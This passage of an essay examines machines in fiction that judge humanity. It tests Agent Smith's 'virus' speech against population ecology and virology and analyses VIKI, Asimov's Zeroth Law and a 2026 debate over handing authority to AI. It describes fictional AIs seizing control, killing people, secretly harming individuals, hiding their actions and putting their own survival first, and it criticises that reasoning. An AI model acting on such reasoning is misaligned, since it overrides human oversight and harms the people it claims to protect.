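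Nobody in the film answers Smith. Morpheus is drugged and says nothing, and Neo's rescue of him shows only that humans can be loyal to their friends, which they could be while still ruining a planet. The sky that humans burnt even supports Smith's charge. The film does undermine his claim that the machines are the cure, by showing that they keep humans in pods, but someone who reads only the quoted speech wouldn't know this. The 2020 lockdown slogan "We are the virus" had even less context, since it left out both Smith and the cure.

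In an interview that Byrne (2020) reported on the website Byteside, Weaving said he was "befuddled" by people who take something they think is cool from the film and "repurpose it to fit themselves", even when the original meaning was quite the opposite. He was talking about the film in general, and he blamed its style as well as its audience, saying that popular culture makes it too easy to think a cool haircut and a gun are all anyone needs.

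## Whether Agent Smith's biology is right

In the virus speech, Smith is wrong that other mammals instinctively reach an equilibrium with their environment. He is partly right that humans multiply until they have used up every resource, but wrong that most viruses do the same. People who quote the speech with approval tend to take its biology for granted.

### How animal populations stop growing

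The scientific idea closest to Smith's equilibrium is *carrying capacity*, which Grainger, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *The Equilibrium Conundrum*, define as the maximum population that a given environment can sustain. Textbooks usually introduce it with the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of animals, K is the carrying capacity, and dN/dt is how fast the population grows. The growth rate r is what each animal would add per year if food and space were unlimited. The bracket gives the share of the capacity still free. It is close to 1 when N is small, so it hardly slows growth, and it falls to zero when N reaches K.

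Suppose that an island can support 1,000 deer and that r is 0.3 a year:

| Deer on the island | Capacity still free | Growth, in deer a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 27 |
| 500 | 50% | 75 |
| 900 | 10% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| 1,200 | −20% | −72 |

The bracket reduces the yearly growth of a herd of 900 from 270 deer to 27, and a herd above 1,000 would shrink.

A deer population can stop growing without the deer agreeing on a limit or knowing how many others there are. *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* builds logistic growth out of just three events: an individual gives birth, an individual dies, or two individuals compete and only one survives. Competition becomes more frequent as the population gets denser, and that is enough to stop growth. K, the carrying capacity, sums up whatever limits the population, which can be food alone or food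 together with predators, according to *Elk population dynamics when carrying capacities vary within and among herds*. Disease can also limit it. If the wolves leave, the number of elk can settle at a new level even though the elk's instincts haven't changed.

Biologists once took seriously something like the instinct Smith describes. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their breeding so that their group does not exhaust its food. Critics including David Lack and George Williams replied that animals that held back would leave fewer young than neighbours that didn't, so the restraint would tend to die out. Some mammals do breed less than they could. In most wolf packs, for example, only one pair has pups, but this results from family life and competition, and it doesn't reliably protect the wolves' food supply.

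### Reindeer, wolves and rabbits

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, as a food reserve for the men at a radio station. The men soon left. The island had plenty of lichen, which reindeer eat in winter, and no wolves. By 1957 there were about 1,350 reindeer, and the Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958) put the herd's average growth at 34 per cent a year. In the summer of 1963 the biologist David Klein and his colleagues counted 6,000, or 47 to the square mile. When Klein returned in 1966, he found skeletons all over the island and 42 living reindeer. Only one was male, and according to the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute, he had abnormal antlers and probably couldn't breed. The herd later died out.

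Klein (1968), in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*, concluded that almost the whole herd had starved in the winter of 1963–64. The reindeer had eaten so much of the lichen that it no longer made up a significant part of their winter diet. Since 1957 the average weight of adult females had fallen by 38 per cent and that of adult males by 43 per cent. The deepest snow in twenty years of records on a neighbouring island then fell that winter. The leg bones of the dead animals had no fat left in the marrow, a sign of starvation.

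The story has become a parable about humanity. Lee (2023), in *NOTE TO FILE*, reprints Klein's paper after a short retelling that includes the line "Welcome to the Anthropocene", the age in which humans dominate the planet. But Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005), in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, argue that the weather killed the reindeer and that overgrazing had little to do with it. Klein had reported a fall from 75 calves per 100 cows in 1957 to 60 in 1963, which suggested a herd in trouble. Miller and colleagues traced the higher figure to the wrong sample and put the ratio at about 60 in both years. They also argue that a herd running out of food would have declined over several years, whereas this one lost 99 per cent of its animals in a single winter. They accept, however, that the loss of lichen would soon have caused serious problems.

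Smith's claim is wrong on either account. In Klein's version, the reindeer did what Smith says only humans do. If Miller and colleagues are right, the herd was still breeding at its full rate in the last summer before the crash, with no sign of an instinct to slow down.

Predators can do the same. Klein also studied Coronation Island in south-eastern Alaska, which had many deer and no wolves until people released two pairs in 1960. According to Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska*, the wolves increased to 13 in four years and the deer became scarce. By 1968 one wolf was left, and deer survived only in rough or densely overgrown places. The best-known case is probably the rabbit in Australia. The essay on Smith by jackrabbitrocks states that 24 wild rabbits, introduced in 1859, were enough to start an invasion of the continent.

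Smith could reply that people put all these animals where they didn't belong, and that mammals stay closer to balance in their native habitats. He would be partly right. Klein thought the crash on St Matthew was typical of islands, whose simple ecosystems lack many of the checks that limit animals elsewhere. But if mammals stay in balance only where predators, diseases and rivals hold them back, then the restraint comes from their surroundings, not from instinct.

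### The balance of nature

Smith's belief in a balance of nature dates back to antiquity. *The "Balance of Nature"* (Simberloff, 2014) reports that Herodotus asked how animals kept up their numbers when some species ate others, and thought that the gods had given predators fewer young than their prey. In 1714 the English clergyman William Derham wrote that the balance of the animal world stays even through all ages. Alfred Russel Wallace, who later discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, questioned the idea in a notebook from about 1855, asking what balance could mean when locusts devastate whole regions.

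In the twentieth century ecologists began to count animals systematically, and the counts rose and fell irregularly. Charles Elton, a founder of animal ecology, wrote in 1930 that the balance of nature "does not exist, and perhaps never has existed." Balance was also hard to define, because every population varies and nobody could say how much it may vary before it stops being balanced. Whether a population seems balanced also depends on how long one watches, since one that swings wildly over ten years may look steady over two hundred. Simberloff calls the balance of nature a *panchreston*, a term that means so many things to different people that it explains nothing.

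Paul Ehrlich was among the critics. In 1967, a year before his book *The Population Bomb*, he and L. C. Birch ridiculed the argument that nature must be in balance because most species neither die out nor increase indefinitely. Ehrlich did much to spread the fear behind the virus speech, but he rejected the standard by which Smith condemns humans. These positions are consistent, since one can worry about human numbers without believing that other animals manage theirs well.

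Ecologists accept that many populations fluctuate within limits and that crowding often slows their growth. Grainger and colleagues point out that most ecological theory still assumes some kind of equilibrium, partly because this makes the mathematics easier, although evidence for equilibrium in nature is surprisingly hard to find. Few scientists now defend the older idea of a fixed balance. According to *Environmental Ethics*, critics of that idea can hardly find a well-informed ecologist to argue against. The idea survives in popular culture, including Smith's speech. National Geographic found it in the lesson Mufasa gives his son in *The Lion King* (1994), and the biologist John Kricher told the magazine that "it's not sound science."

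### Whether humans multiply until everything is gone

When *The Matrix* came out, human population growth had been slowing for more than thirty years. According to Our World in Data, growth peaked at 2.3 per cent a year in 1963 and is now 0.9 per cent. The population would double in about 30 years at the 1963 rate, compared with 77 years at the current one. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* describes how growth per person tended to rise with the population for some twelve thousand years. Since about 1962, when there were a little over three billion people, it has fallen as the population has risen, as the logistic equation would predict.

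Population growth has slowed because women are having fewer children. They had more than five on average in the 1960s, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the figure at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, or slightly more where many children die young. The UN expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. Most of the growth up to 2054 will come from the large number of people who are now young and will have children, even if their families are small. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which have 28 per cent of the world's people.

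The peak may come much sooner. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, in *Terra Incognita* (2026), estimate that humanity is probably below replacement fertility this year for the first time. Of the 236 countries and territories they examined, the local trend in fertility was downward in 219 and levelling off in none. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that their model has the population peaking in 2056, and Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) gives the peak as about nine billion. One likely reason their projection differs from the UN's is that the UN assumes a slight recovery in countries where fertility is now very low, while the two economists see little that would bring it back to 2.1.

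The reindeer on St Matthew stopped multiplying because they died, whereas human population growth has slowed while people live longer and have more food. Global life expectancy has risen by 8.4 years since 1995, and the food supply per person has also grown. Growth has slowed because people are having smaller families, mostly for reasons unrelated to protecting the planet. Even so, humans are one of the few mammals known to cut their birth rate sharply when food is plentiful, which is nearly the reverse of what Smith says about them.

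Smith is more accurate about the damage humans do. Other species have often disappeared where people have spread, and this began long before industry. jackrabbitrocks mentions the dwarf elephants and dwarf hippos of Cyprus, which died out about 10,000 years ago. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated that around a million animal and plant species were at risk of extinction, many within decades, and that humans had significantly altered three quarters of the land surface. Farming takes up nearly half of all habitable land. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo calculated in 2018 that wild mammals make up about 4 per cent of the world's mammals by weight, humans about 36 per cent and their livestock 60 per cent. The World Meteorological Organization found that 2024 was the hottest year on record, about 1.55°C above the late nineteenth-century average. Greenhouse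 gases from human activity are the main cause of that warming.

Some of the evidence is less bleak. Kristen Saban and John Wiens studied 912 recorded extinctions from the past five centuries and reported in 2025 that extinction rates had fallen in several groups of plants and animals over the last hundred years. Many of the losses happened on islands, often because of rats, goats and other animals that people had brought. But Saban and Wiens warned against treating the past as a guide to the future, because the main threat today is habitat destruction on the continents.

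Population size alone does not explain any of this damage. The UN report says that population growth can make environmental problems worse, but that a sustainable future "hinges more on human behaviours than on human numbers." The economist Lucas Chancel estimated in 2022 that the top tenth of emitters caused nearly half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2019, and the bottom half about 12 per cent. This weakens a charge against the whole species, but the population could peak in 2056 and the climate still go on warming if people continue to burn coal, oil and gas.

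Smith also says that humans can survive only by moving to a new area. Many have moved, but farmers have worked the Nile valley for more than five thousand years.

### What viruses do

A virus is DNA or RNA in a protein coat. It has no metabolism and can't copy itself. When it enters a suitable cell, the cell's machinery makes new copies, which may infect other cells. A virus therefore consumes no natural resources in Smith's sense, and it depends on its host far more closely than humans depend on any one place.

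A virus's dependence on its host can limit how much harm it does. The number of new infections each host causes is roughly the number it causes per day multiplied by the number of days it stays infectious. A strain that infects one new host every two days and kills in four days will infect two. A milder strain that infects one every four days but leaves its host alive and infectious for twenty days will infect five, and will tend to replace the deadlier strain.

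The myxoma virus became milder after scientists released it in Australia in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, usually within two weeks. Mosquitoes carried the virus between living rabbits, so a rabbit that survived longer passed it on to more of the others. Within a few years, the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues found that strains that killed roughly 70 to 95 per cent of infected rabbits had become the most common. The mildest strains spread less well because mosquitoes picked up less virus from rabbits that were hardly ill. In *A Flaw of Reasoning in the Original Matrix*, arekexcelsior2 (2005) argues against Smith that viruses succeed by becoming milder, but this is too general. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, yet it has survived for thousands of years because an infected animal can bite others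 before it dies.

Most viruses never make a person ill. A litre of seawater contains billions of them, most of which infect bacteria and other microbes. The virologist Curtis Suttle estimated in 2007 that viruses kill about a fifth of the ocean's microbes, by mass, every day. The burst cells release carbon and nutrients that other microbes live on. Viruses also help to stop any one strain of bacteria from taking over, because a strain's viruses encounter it more often when it is common. They therefore help to keep populations in the sea in check, a role Smith gives to the instincts of mammals.

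Mammals and viruses are also less separate than Smith thinks. About 8 per cent of human DNA comes from viruses that infected our ancestors and stayed in the genome. One of those viral genes now makes a protein that helps to form the placenta, and other mammals use similar genes from other viruses for the same purpose.

### From likeness to sentence

Even if humans were exactly like a virus, it would not follow that anyone should get rid of them. Smith gives no argument for moving from description to accusation. The philosopher David Hume observed in 1740 that writers on morals often move in this way from what is to what ought to be, and arekexcelsior2 calls Smith's version an "anthropomorphic ethical leap".

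To fill the gap, Smith would need a rule such as "whatever spreads like a virus should be destroyed", which hardly anybody believes. Humans eradicated smallpox, a success the World Health Organization declared in 1980, because it had killed hundreds of millions of people. Nobody wants to clear the viruses out of the sea. The case against humans would also have to rest on the harm they do, and comparing them to smallpox adds nothing to the figures on extinction and warming.

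Smith would have a stronger argument if he compared humans to rats instead of a virus. Conservationists poison rats on islands to save seabirds, and most people who care about wildlife approve. If damage to other species justifies killing rats, Smith could ask why it doesn't justify killing humans, who have done far more of it. This is harder to answer than anything he actually says, because it applies a rule that people already accept.

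But people who accept the poisoning of rats usually also believe that a rat's life matters less than the survival of a species, and that there is no gentler way to stop the damage. Few would say that a human life matters less than the survival of a species, and biology can't show that they should. There are also gentler ways to stop the damage humans do, because humans can change their behavior. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it is now slowly recovering.

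## VIKI and the Zeroth Law: I, Robot, 2004

VIKI, the computer that controls the robots in *I, Robot*, wants to keep humans safe, whereas Agent Smith wants a world without them. Her argument is harder to dismiss than his because it begins with a rule most people would want a robot to follow. Isaac Asimov wrote that rule, and by 1950 he had shown how it could lead machines to take over the world.

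### The Three Laws

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, a short story set on Mercury, stated all three of his Laws of Robotics together for the first time. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

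Asimov worked out the Three Laws of Robotics with the magazine editor John W. Campbell in 1940, according to Roger Clarke, who studied the laws for lessons they might offer designers of real information technology. According to Schools Wikipedia's *Three Laws of Robotics* (2007), Asimov was bored with stories in which robots destroyed their creators. He thought a robot should have safeguards, as a knife has a handle.

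VIKI's argument depends on the second half of the First Law, which forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. Asimov added this clause because of a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough, in which people must not kill but need not strive "officiously to keep alive". The clause stops a robot from standing by while someone drowns, but the duty to step in has no obvious limit, since people come to harm all the time by smoking, driving and going to war.

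Deleting the clause does not make robots safe either. In Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot", engineers remove it because robots keep destroying themselves to rescue people from small doses of radiation. A robot without the clause could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

The laws can also conflict. In "Runaround", a robot called Speedy has orders to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool, but his makers have given him an unusually strong Third Law. He circles the pool because his drives to obey the order and to protect himself are about equally strong.

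### From a human being to humanity

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", set in 2052, four enormous computers called the Machines run the world's economy, and war and famine have ended. Then small problems appear. World Steel produces 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking orders from a computer, is disobeying the Machines to discredit them. He wants to outlaw the group.

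Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that the Machines are making the mistakes on purpose. They know which executives disobey and allow for it in their instructions. The errors cost members of the Society their jobs and influence. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. The Machines are robots, so the First Law binds them.
2. They work for everybody at once, so in their version of the law "humanity" replaces "a human being".
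3. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else.
4. The likeliest cause of disruption is the destruction of the Machines.
5. The Machines must therefore protect themselves first, for humanity's sake.
6. They may do a little harm to a few people in order to protect themselves.
7. People would be unhappy to learn this, so the Machines must hide it.

Step 2 is the *Zeroth Law*, although Asimov didn't yet call it that. Its small change of wording allows a robot to injure a person, which the original law forbids. By step 5 it has also moved the Machines' survival from the lowest priority to the highest. Researchers would call this survival an instrumental goal, since the Machines protect themselves only because humanity needs them.

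The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that the Machines in the story break the First Law only by causing very minor harm. One man loses his factory and gets another job. But Calvin accepts that they might go much further. She says that humanity might be happier in a farming society with "less culture and less people", and that the Machines would then have to bring that about, preferably without telling anyone. They might therefore reduce the population, as an AI judging humanity on environmental grounds would, but they would do it for the sake of human happiness.

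Calvin admits that she is guessing. When Byerley asked a Machine about the steel, it replied only, "The matter admits of no explanation." She takes this to mean that an explanation would hurt people. Her theory would fit almost any evidence, since she treats the Machines' errors as deliberate and their silence as kindness. No human can check the Machines, because engineers built them in ten stages, using each electronic brain to design a more complicated one. Byerley calls the idea horrible, and Calvin answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!" She also believes that Byerley, the only one in the room to object, is himself a robot.

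Asimov soon gave a more sceptical view to the detective Elijah Baley in *The Caves of Steel* (1954). Baley reflects bitterly that a robot may not harm a human being unless it is clever enough to persuade itself that the harm is for the person's long-term good.

*Robots and Empire* (1985) names the Zeroth Law and tests it on a much larger scale. The robot Daneel formulates the law, and his friend Giskard, who can read and influence minds, is the first to act on it. The scientist Mandamus has a device that will make the Earth radioactive. According to TV Tropes' *Robots and Empire* page, Giskard lets him use it on a 150-year setting, hoping to drive people to leave and settle the galaxy. This reverses the "humans are the virus" trope, because Giskard sacrifices the planet for humanity.

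Giskard can't be sure that he has done more good than harm, and the doubt destroys his brain. As he shuts down, he gives his mental powers to Daneel. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set many thousands of years later, Daneel has been secretly steering human history ever since. He explains that a robot can estimate an injury to a person, whereas "humanity is an abstraction." He wants to help join all people into one galaxy-wide mind, because the law would be workable if he could judge the welfare of a single mind instead of many separate people.

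### How a murder mystery became I, Robot

The 2004 film began as *Hardwired*, a script by Jeff Vintar that was unrelated to Asimov's *I, Robot*, in which an investigator questions machines about a scientist's death. After Twentieth Century Fox acquired the rights to Asimov's book, Vintar worked the Three Laws and Susan Calvin into the script, and Akiva Goldsman rewrote it. The credits describe the film as "suggested by" the book. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Harlan Ellison, who created the hate-filled computer AM, had written a screenplay of the book in 1978. Asimov praised it, but no studio made it.

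In Chicago in 2035, Alfred Lanning, who wrote the Three Laws in the film's world, falls to his death at the headquarters of U.S. Robotics. Detective Del Spooner suspects Sonny, a robot that Lanning built with the ability to ignore the laws. Sonny did kill Lanning, but at Lanning's request. VIKI, the AI that controls the company's newest robots, had been watching Lanning so closely that his death was the only warning he could send. Under her control, the robots impose a curfew, confine people to their homes and attack those who resist.

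### VIKI's argument

Shapiro, in *The Zeroth Law of Robotics and the Robot Unconscious*, quotes the speech in which VIKI explains herself to Spooner, Calvin and Sonny. Set out as steps, with one that she leaves unstated, her argument is:

1. The Three Laws charge robots with keeping humans safe.
2. Despite the robots' best efforts, humans wage war, "toxify" the Earth and keep finding new ways to destroy themselves.
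3. Humans are therefore unfit to look after their own survival.
4. The survival of humanity matters more than the lives and freedom of individual people. (VIKI leaves this step out.)
5. Robots must therefore take control, even though some people will die and everyone will lose some freedom.

VIKI objects to pollution only because humans harm themselves with it, so she would not object if it killed every whale but left people unharmed. Shapiro suggests that under the Zeroth Law robots finally hold humans responsible for planetary disasters, but this makes VIKI sound more like an environmentalist than she is.

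Step 2 is largely true. Step 3 is an exaggeration, since humans have so far survived their wars, but anyone who worries about nuclear weapons will see her point. The argument fails at step 5, even for someone who accepts step 4, which most critics of VIKI would attack. If humans are bad at looking after themselves, it doesn't follow that VIKI would be better at it. She examines their record but never her own, which already includes imprisoning her designer. She also puts every robot under one computer, so a single mistake of hers could harm everyone at once. And she doesn't show that milder measures would fail, such as those of Asimov's Machines, which kept the peace by ruining a few careers.

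### Whether she obeys her rules or rewrites them

Lanning seems to think that VIKI obeys her rules too well. In a recorded message, he tells Spooner that revolution is the only logical outcome of the Three Laws. VIKI says the laws are all that guide her. The First Law's ban on letting people come to harm through inaction gives this reading some support, because a robot that took it literally would have to stop people from going to war. But the First Law also forbids injuring anyone, and VIKI's robots kill people. A robot that obeyed both parts literally would probably get stuck, like Speedy at the selenium pool in Asimov's "Runaround".

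Calvin accuses VIKI of distorting the laws, and VIKI's own words support the accusation. She says her understanding of the laws has "evolved", and she now applies them to humanity instead of to each human being. Giskard changes the law in the same way, since nobody programmed the Zeroth Law into him. But his doubt about his decision destroys him, while VIKI shows no doubt.

A third reading is that VIKI reasons soundly from a bad rule, that she must maximise the number of people who survive. In a 2006 article on robots and utilitarianism, the philosopher Christopher Grau used her to ask whether anyone should build a machine that sacrifices individuals for the greater good. Shapiro warns that the Zeroth Law can lead to a false morality in which the ends justify the means. The film sets up this reading when it explains why Spooner hates robots. After a road accident, a robot saved him from drowning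 and left a twelve-year-old girl to die, because it put his chance of survival at 45 per cent and hers at 11. Spooner thinks a human would have tried to save the girl.

A rule about totals can justify a lot of killing. Suppose there are eight billion people and VIKI's takeover would kill a million of them. Under this rule, the takeover would be justified if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than one eightieth of a percentage point, since that fraction of eight billion is a million. If it raised the risk by the same amount, the expected loss would be a million lives on top of the million killed in the takeover. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction that precisely, and VIKI doesn't try. The third reading is right about why her rule is dangerous, but it overstates how logical she is. The second explains her better, because she had to change the law before she could apply it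 in this way.

Machine-ethics researchers have found problems in the original laws too. Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories, taken together, undermine the idea that a set of rules can reliably control a robot. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to adapt the First Law for software agents, and defining "harm" was one of their main difficulties. VIKI also has to decide what counts as harm, and she decides that losing one's freedom hardly does.

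### Sonny's answer

Sonny at first pretends to agree with VIKI. He takes Calvin hostage at gunpoint, then winks at Spooner to show he is bluffing. When VIKI asks whether he sees the logic of her plan, he says he does, but that "it just seems too heartless."

People often reasonably argue as Sonny does, though his answer may sound weak because he doesn't identify a mistake in VIKI's reasoning. If a chain of plausible steps leads to a monstrous conclusion, that is a reason to doubt one of the steps. Sonny can do this because Lanning allowed him to disregard the laws. The film's alternative to a machine that follows rules is therefore one that is free to break them, and a robot like Sonny is safe only if he has good judgement.

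The heroes plan to destroy VIKI by injecting her brain with tiny robots called nanites. Sonny is carrying them when Calvin starts to fall, and Spooner shouts at him to save her. A robot that counted lives would destroy VIKI first, since the whole city is at stake. Sonny throws the nanites to Spooner and saves Calvin, and Spooner jumps down and destroys VIKI, who is still insisting that her logic is undeniable. The scene reverses the choice the robot made at the car accident. Spooner and Sonny save both Calvin and the city, so they sacrifice nothing by following their principle.

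A 2004 review in Christianity Today identified the film's main question as whether human safety is the highest good, and approved of the film for reversing Asimov's almost utopian ending. But VIKI is easier to argue against than Asimov's Machines. She kills people, so an audience can reject her without a theory of freedom. The Machines keep everyone fed and at peace, and only a few people suffer slightly. Someone who objects to them has to argue that people should run their own affairs even if they do it worse.

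### Whether people should hand over decisions, November 2026

Leaders of AI companies argued about almost exactly this in November 2026, in a dispute over superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to such systems and in many cases should. On this view, once AI can cure diseases, prevent disasters and "safeguard humans from harming themselves" better than people can, keeping humans in control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing over authority to adopting self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers once statistics show the cars are safer.

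VIKI's argument is similar, but she seized power, whereas these employees imagine people giving it up voluntarily. Some who expect a handover do not welcome it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who says that rule by AI is "not my preferred outcome" but better than everyone dying. The blogger Scott Alexander is more positive. Teslo quotes him as writing that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it shared their values, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity."

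Executives at rival companies objected publicly. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will sideline humans. He says in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

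Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. In a post quoted in Newsweek (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*), he called it "absurd" to think he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He argued that people should not give up legitimacy or the right to govern themselves "at the altar of efficiency or security." Asimov's Machines would have to answer this objection. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. Axios stood by its article.

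Mills had cited Amodei's earlier remarks, including a February interview in which he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's post did not address the earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, but thinks the only workable alternative to a handover that any AI company has is not building superintelligent AI. The remarks Mills quotes show that Amodei wants AI to make some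 very important decisions, but they fall far short of showing that he wants it to rule.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and that Amodei used the same words about letting AI govern. Amodei distinguishes governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and has mixed views about how far to automate those tasks. The distinction is sensible because people can count road deaths and take a bad car off the road, but they have no comparable statistics for running a civilisation and may be unable to remove an AI ruler.

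It may be hard to keep to in practice, because many separate tasks can add up to governing. In "The Evitable Conflict", the official who runs the Northern Region tells Byerley that the Machine is "only a tool after all", and it does nothing but answer questions about the economy. By the end of the story, Calvin thinks the Machines have taken charge of humanity's future. Nobody could check their work because earlier machines had helped to design them. Amodei similarly wants to limit how independently AI can build the next generation of AI, because its abilities might grow faster than people can control. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September.

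## The Day the Earth Stood Still, 1951 and 2008: from nuclear warning to ecological verdict

In the 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a group of planets has given robots a single task, stopping aggression, and the power to destroy any planet that commits it. Amodei's distinction between giving AI a task and letting it govern would be hard to apply to this arrangement. The 2008 remake keeps the robot and the alien who travels with it, but its aliens condemn humans for damaging the Earth. Both films are based on a 1940 magazine story in which the robot turns out to be in charge and accuses nobody.

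### The robot as master, 1940

In Harry Bates's *Farewell to the Master*, a ship appears in Washington, and two days later a godlike man and an eight-foot robot of green metal step out. The man has just introduced himself as Klaatu and the robot as Gnut when somebody in a tree shoots him dead. The killer, who is mentally ill, keeps crying that the devil has come to kill everyone on Earth, which is close to the plot of the 2008 film.

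Gnut has reason to resent humans. They have killed his companion, Klaatu, and scientists then use electric currents, heat, acid and every known kind of ray to make sure that the robot can never move again. The Smithsonian Institution builds a museum wing around him, where a recorded lecture asks visitors to be respectful in case his civilisation sends someone to retaliate. Cliff Sutherland, a news photographer, hides there overnight and discovers that Gnut still moves. The robot is trying to rebuild Klaatu from a recording of his voice. When a tank fires at Gnut, he smashes its gun and lets the crew run away.

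The new Klaatu lives for only a few minutes because the recording was imperfect. Cliff brings Gnut the original recording equipment so that the robot can correct the faults, and asks him to tell his master that the killing was an accident. Gnut replies that he knows it was an accident, but that Cliff has misunderstood: "I am the master."

Cliff goes numb when he hears this, although Gnut has shown him only restraint. Gnut has a grievance and the power to punish humanity for it but, unlike most of the machines in later stories, he doesn't blame the human race for what one disturbed man did.

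### A warning about violence, 1951

Julian Blaustein, who produced the 1951 film, searched more than two hundred stories and novels for one that could carry a message about the Cold War. He wanted to promote a strong United Nations. The Korean War had just begun, and according to TCM's *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, he was afraid that studio head Darryl Zanuck would reject a plea for peace. Zanuck thought it was good entertainment and told him to go ahead.

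The screenwriter, Edmund North, kept the landing in Washington and the shooting, renamed the robot Gort, and gave Klaatu a warning to deliver. Other planets know that humans have nuclear weapons and will soon have spaceships, and fear what they will do with both. Klaatu survives the first shot, escapes from hospital and takes a room in a boarding house to find out what people are like. To show his power, he stops electrical equipment all over the world for half an hour, except where this would kill people. Soldiers then kill him, and Gort revives him long enough to address a crowd of scientists.

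Scientific American's *Reel Life* reprints much of Klaatu's speech. Several planets have built a race of robots to patrol space and automatically attack any aggressor, and their people now live without armies. He tells the scientists, "It is no concern of ours how you run your own planet," but warns that the robots will reduce the Earth to a cinder if humans take their violence into space. In the version on IMDb, he admits that the system isn't perfect and says the decision is up to them.

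Klaatu's charge in the 1951 film is much narrower than in the remake. Humans may fight each other, and presumably ruin their own planet, as long as they leave other planets alone. Self-defence gives those planets a clear reason to intervene, and they say in advance what humans must do to be safe.

The punishment is much harder to defend. It would kill everyone on Earth, including people who opposed the attack and children who had never heard of it. The other planets accepted the robots voluntarily, but humans must accept them or risk obliteration. Washington State University's notes on *The Day the Earth Stood Still* explain that the robots' response to aggression is irrevocable, so nobody can overrule them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Day the Earth Stood Still, The* calls the robots the true masters and describes the plan as "an authoritarian proposal for a supposedly liberal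 film." In an essay marking the film's seventieth anniversary, Larry Klaes asks whether the machines run everything and use Klaatu as a reassuring face.

The film is inconsistent about whether the robots act automatically. Klaatu says they do, yet he fears what Gort will do if soldiers kill him, and he teaches a woman called Helen Benson three words that will stop it. If a few words can stop one robot, the system allows at least some mercy. In North's script, Helen asked whether Gort could give life as well as take it, and Klaatu said yes. The censors insisted that only God could give life, so in the film Klaatu says that power belongs to "the almighty spirit", though Gort keeps the power to destroy the Earth.

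### From warning to sentence, 2008

David Scarpa started writing the remake in 2005. He thought the original film was still relevant, but that the ways humans could destroy themselves had changed, so he replaced nuclear war with environmental damage. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans that year, influenced him. In an MTV News interview quoted on the religion website Patheos, Keanu Reeves, who plays Klaatu, said that "instead of being man against man, it's more about man against nature". The director, Scott Derrickson, thought reports of the environmental message were a little exaggerated, according to io9's *New “Earth Stood Still” Isn’t Just Eco-Horror*.

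Scarpa and Reeves describe different charges against humanity. In Scarpa's, humans are destroying themselves, so they are victims as well as culprits, and anyone who wanted to help would try to keep them alive. VIKI starts from this charge in *I, Robot*. In Reeves's, humans are destroying nature, so the victims are other species, and a rescuer might have no reason to spare people. The finished film follows Reeves. Moskowitz (2008) joked in *'The Day the Earth Stood Still' Remake Goes Green* that the new Klaatu wouldn't care if humans blew themselves to bits, provided they didn't take other species and a rare habitable planet with them.

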